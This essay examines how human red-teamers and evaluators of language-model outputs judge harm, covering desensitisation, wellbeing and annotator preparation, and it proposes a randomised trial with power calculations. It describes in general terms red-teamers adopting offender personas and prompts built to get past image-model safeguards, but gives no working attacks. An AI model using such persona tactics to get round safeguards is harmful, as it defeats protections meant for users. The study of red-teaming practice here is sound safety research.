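Software now does much of the labelling, but people's judgements shape how it labels. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse datasets of adversarial prompts. One had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Another looked through some outputs, then wrote instructions for a language model to judge the rest. If his threshold for calling an output harmful had shifted by then, the model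 could have applied the shifted threshold to everything it judged.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, found that researchers often adopt criteria for harm from earlier datasets, classifiers or instructions to automated judges without stating them. When it compared eight ways of judging the same outputs, the choice of judge and cut-off changed how often attacks seemed to succeed and, in one comparison, which model seemed more robust. The human labels came from a single annotator, so the study could not check for drift in that person's judgement by comparing their labels with anyone else's. The paper treats these labels as one reference, not as the truth.

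### How red-teaming differs from moderation

Unlike moderators, who review material that other people have made, red-teamers have to get the system to produce it. According to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, red-teamers may adopt the persona of someone like a harasser or a terrorist, invent a plan that this person might use against the system, and then judge whether the output is harmful. They may first have to study how such people talk. One red-teamer quoted in the paper proposed "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work" as a motto for the job.

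Red-teamers are harder to prepare by staged exposure, because a trainer can sort a collection of images from mild to severe but can't show a red-teamer in advance what she will think up. Getting used to reading threats may also do little to reduce her guilt about having asked for them.

Red-teamers who rate the responses to their own attacks also have a stake in the rating. An attack succeeds if the output is harmful, so they may be inclined to call it harmful, which would lower their criterion c. Desensitisation would probably raise c, so the two effects could mask each other. Gillespie and colleagues describe an early project at the AI company Anthropic in which several hundred crowdworkers both attacked a chatbot and assessed its responses. The annotators in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* did not rate responses to their own prompts, which seems a sensible precaution.

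### What the work does to red-teamers

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teamers' mental health is a matter of workplace safety. The position paper contains no new measurements. Its evidence about red-teamers comes mainly from press accounts and an interview study of red-teamers by Zhang and colleagues. According to Pendse and colleagues, Zhang's participants reported intrusive thoughts, poor sleep, constant alertness and moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame over having done or witnessed something that violates one's moral code. They also felt worse about themselves the better they were at red-teaming.

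Interviews like these show that red-teaming can hurt people, but not how often. Anthropic measured crowdworkers' well-being in its early study published in 2022 and found that they felt positive about their tasks. Both findings may be right, since a crowdworker who does a few short tasks has a different job from someone who plays offenders for a living.

The rest of the paper's case relies on analogy. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression and anxiety. Red-teamers hurt nobody, so the closest comparison is a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the learner was not real. These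 signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text.

Even this comparison is loose, because the learner seemed to suffer in front of the participants, whereas a chatbot that writes a racist joke or a recipe for a weapon usually shows no sign of pain. The experiment also can't show how months of judging such outputs affect people.

Pendse and colleagues suggest remedies from other jobs that resemble red-teaming. Like actors, red-teamers could "de-role" after a session, perhaps by closing a separate user account they keep for playing offenders, and then discuss with colleagues how it felt. Managers could give them varied projects, as some advise for social workers, and tell them which safety features resulted from their findings. These ideas are reasonable, but Pendse and colleagues also pass on the advice to imagine bulletproof glass, which did not reduce intrusions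 in McDonough and colleagues' experiment.

#### Balancing sensitisation with desensitisation

Pendse and colleagues adopt the idea, from Steiger and colleagues' work on moderators, that reviewers need to balance sensitisation with desensitisation. They mean that reviewers should keep an emotional distance from the content at work but strengthen their protective reactions to distressing events in everyday life. "Sensitisation" here is something a person cultivates on purpose, not the stronger response that can follow repeated exposure.

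The paper offers no evidence that red-teamers can switch their reactions off at work and on again at home. Some moderators and police staff were numb at work but distressed outside it. Detachment may also make red-teamers worse at the job, because they may lose a clue that an output is cruel, namely their own reaction to it.

Pendse and colleagues call for randomised trials of their suggestions, with distress or trauma scales as outcomes. Such trials would show whether red-teamers felt better, but not whether they had begun to label outputs differently.

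### Harm that people feel and harm they have to work out

Whether numbness affects labels probably depends on what makes an output harmful. A gory image, a hateful rant or a message urging someone towards suicide upsets most readers, and that reaction alerts them to the problem. With other outputs, readers have to work out the harm by reasoning. For example, a dry list of steps for breaking into a hospital's computer network may look like any other manual, and much of the danger depends on whether the steps work.

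#### Feelings as a clue

For *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people each judged about 50 AI-generated images made from prompts meant to get past safeguards. The form had questions about bias, sexual content and violence, but many of the 5,372 optional comments were about feelings. Annotators mentioned fear 233 times and sadness 62 times, and some called images "vile" or "sickening".

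Comments that expressed concern for others or moral disgust tended to accompany higher harm ratings. The result for disgust is uncertain because a language model classified the comments. In a test on other texts, only 31% of those it labelled as expressing moral disgust did so, and it missed 80% of those that did. It did better on concern for others, where 75% of the labels it applied were correct.

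Feelings also misled some annotators. Some found distorted faces, a common fault in generated images, disturbing, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. An evaluator who has seen hundreds of malformed faces might stop reacting to them and so become more accurate.

Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate, from 0 to 4, how harmful each image was to them and how harmful other people would find it. Women's ratings averaged 0.98 for themselves and 1.21 for others, and men's averaged 0.77 and 1.13. People can apparently report more harm than they feel, so an employer could ask evaluators both questions over time. If an evaluator's ratings for herself fell while her ratings for others held steady, she would probably have become desensitised but still be judging content as strictly as before. This check would be imperfect because people may guess at others' reactions from their own.

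#### When the danger lies in the details

Several of the 22 participants told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that they struggled to decide whether an output was harmful. A model asked how to build a bomb might give instructions that are wrong or fictional, and the evaluator has to decide whether to mark the answer harmful because the model tried to help, or only if the instructions would work. Some responses open with a refusal and then provide the harmful content. One participant said that judging an answer about poison gas requires a professional, but none of the participants had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red-teaming.

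People who cannot check the content may judge by the wording. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) later analysed the ratings and found 100-point differences between prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording. These extreme cases show that wording can outweigh meaning, but not how often it does. The participants were also rating requests, whereas an evaluator who reads the model's answer has more information.

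An evaluator who judges outputs by their wording may rate them much the same as she becomes calmer, but her ratings may have been poor from the start. She needs more knowledge or a specialist to ask.

#### Numbness and familiarity as different risks

The following is inference, because these studies did not test how numbness or familiarity changes judgements of model outputs.

Desensitisation should affect judgements of upsetting content more than judgements of technical content. An evaluator who is upset by messages encouraging self-harm might use that reaction to pick them out of a long conversation. If the reaction fades, her response criterion (c) should rise, and her sensitivity (d′) may also fall if she relied on the reaction to tell cruel encouragement from clumsy sympathy. Her judgement of a network manual should not change in this way, because the manual never upset her.

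Familiarity should threaten judgements more when an evaluator has to reason out the harm, because it encourages her to skip the checking. Suppose that 95 of every 100 answers about breaking into networks are useless to an attacker. After seeing hundreds of them, she may pass the next one because it looks familiar. If she passes every answer this way, she is right 95% of the time but misses all the answers that would help an attacker. She would also fail to distinguish the dangerous answers from the others if she flagged everything on the topic, including harmless explanations of how networks work.

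Experience can also improve an evaluator's judgement. A security expert may spot the one dangerous step because she has seen it before. But experience can mislead her if she recognises the topic and assumes she therefore knows the answer.

The subject of a message doesn't always determine which of the two kinds of harm it involves. A message about suicide may contain practical information as well as cruelty. Some hate speech has no slurs and sounds like ordinary political commentary, so a reader has to know the background to see what it implies.

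### A preparation that made people stricter

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, used that veiled kind of hate speech to test whether something people do before they start labelling can change their ratings. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, and each labelled ten invented social media posts about immigration, religion or gender. Sixty of them first went through these steps:

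1. They read a short story about a public dispute, such as a town hall meeting over housing for migrants.
2. They discussed its themes with a chatbot, which asked up to five questions about their own lives.
3. The software turned the conversation into a short first-person account, which they could reread while they labelled the posts.

The 44 people who labelled without the preparation gave an average rating of 2.78 on a scale from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), compared with 3.12 among those who had been through it (p = 0.029). They gave the "clearly harmful" rating 9.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% for those who had been prepared.

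More of the prepared group had labelled posts about immigration, so the two averages cover somewhat different mixes of posts. That can't explain the whole difference, because the prepared group gave higher average ratings to 25 of the 30 posts. The effect varied by topic. Posts about religion had an average rating of 2.53 without the preparation and 3.33 with it, while ratings of posts about gender hardly differed (2.94 without and 2.88 with).

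Munir and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to notice harm. Their main counterargument is that agreement was lower in the prepared group, whereas a shared hint should have pushed everyone towards the same answer. This argument is weak, because some people take a hint more readily than others, which would also increase disagreement.

The comparison group also had no story and no conversation. Recalling their own experiences may have made people stricter, but so might the story or thinking about the subject for longer. A group that chatted about something unrelated would help separate these explanations.

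The preparation moved ratings in the opposite direction from what desensitisation would predict, but it was not exposure training. The result still makes it plausible that what evaluators do before they start can change what they call harmful. That change may not have been an improvement. Munir and colleagues chose posts that people can reasonably read in different ways and treated no set of labels as correct, so we can't tell from their results whether the preparation changed how well evaluators distinguished harmful posts from harmless ones (d′) or how readily they called a post harmful (c).

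### No direct test so far

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, for papers from 2025 onwards, found no experiment that gave people exposure training and measured how they then rated model outputs. The searches did not cover psychology journals, so such an experiment may exist. Present evidence does not show whether exposure training makes evaluators of model outputs more lenient, stricter or more accurate.

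A trial could find out. It would resemble the one suggested earlier for moderators, but would need extra arms and test items suited to model outputs:

1. Researchers randomly assign evaluators to exposure training, neutral practice or coping training, each lasting the same number of hours. The exposure arm practises the rules on harmful outputs that become gradually more severe, with supervision and the right to stop. The neutral arm practises the same rules on spam and other dull violations. The coping arm learns ways to manage stress and sees no disturbing outputs.
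2. All evaluators label anchor items before training, just after it, and again after six weeks of ordinary work. The items are unmarked in the queue, and each evaluator gets a different matched set each time.
3. Panels of experts agree on the correct labels under the written rules before the trial begins. Security specialists judge the answers about networks, for example, and clinicians the messages about self-harm. They include borderline items, but leave out those on which they can't agree.
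4. Half of the anchor items involve felt harm and half involve reasoned harm. The share of harmful items stays the same in all three tests, and nobody receives feedback on these items.
5. The researchers calculate c and d′ for each kind of harm. They also measure distress during the task and count intrusions over the following week.

The people who analyse the results should not know which arm is which until they have finished. They should also analyse all participants in their randomly assigned arms, and follow up with those who quit.

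The neutral arm controls for the effects of practice alone, and the coping arm helps show whether a change comes from seeing harmful outputs or from being calmer. The table gives the most likely interpretation of some possible results.

| Exposure arm compared with neutral practice | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Less distress, with c and d′ about the same | Training made the work easier without changing judgements much |
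| Less distress, and higher c for felt harm only | Evaluators became more lenient as their reactions weakened |
| Same distress, but higher c | Something other than numbness, such as comparing each item with the extreme examples in training |
| Lower d′ for reasoned harm | Training taught people to recognise topics instead of checking details |

If c also rose in the coping arm, calmness would be a better explanation than exposure.

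#### How many people it would take

The trial has to be large enough to detect the smallest shift that would matter. Suppose this is a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in c between two arms. If c has a standard deviation of 0.4 across evaluators, the difference is 0.12, the same as in the earlier invented example, where an evaluator missed two more harmful items in every hundred.

For two arms of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of people in each is

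n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

where δ is the standardised shift. A two-sided test at the 5% level makes z₁ 1.96. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists, z₂ must be 0.84. That gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² = 15.68 / 0.09 = 174.2

The trial therefore needs about 175 evaluators per arm, or 525 in all. If a fifth of them dropped out before the last test, the researchers would have to recruit 219 per arm to keep 175. By the same approximation, a comparison between groups of 60 and 44, as in the experiment by Munir and colleagues, would detect a shift of 0.3 only about a third of the time.

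The figure of 175 is for one planned comparison of one outcome. If the researchers compared all three pairs of arms and tightened the significance level accordingly, they would need about 233 people per arm. They could need fewer if they used the test before training to adjust for how strict each person was to begin with. If c before and after training had a correlation of 0.5, about 131 per arm would be enough for the single comparison.

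The number of anchor items also affects how many people a study needs. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.4 comes from a test with 40 harmful and 40 harmless items, and people flag about 70% of the harmful items and 30% of the harmless ones. With only ten of each, the measured values of c would vary more by chance, and detecting the same change of 0.12 would take about 245 people per arm.

Even with 175 people per arm, a finding of no difference would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.21 standard deviations. That would rule out a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, but not one of 0.2 or less. A shift that small could still matter to a company that judges millions of outputs.

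Few teams that rate model outputs are likely to be this large, so several companies would probably have to run the trial together. Crowdworkers would be easier to recruit, and testing them could show whether exposure training changes newcomers' judgements. But they would be a poor substitute for red-teamers who have spent a year inventing harmful requests, so the trial would need a separate sample of red-teamers with that experience.
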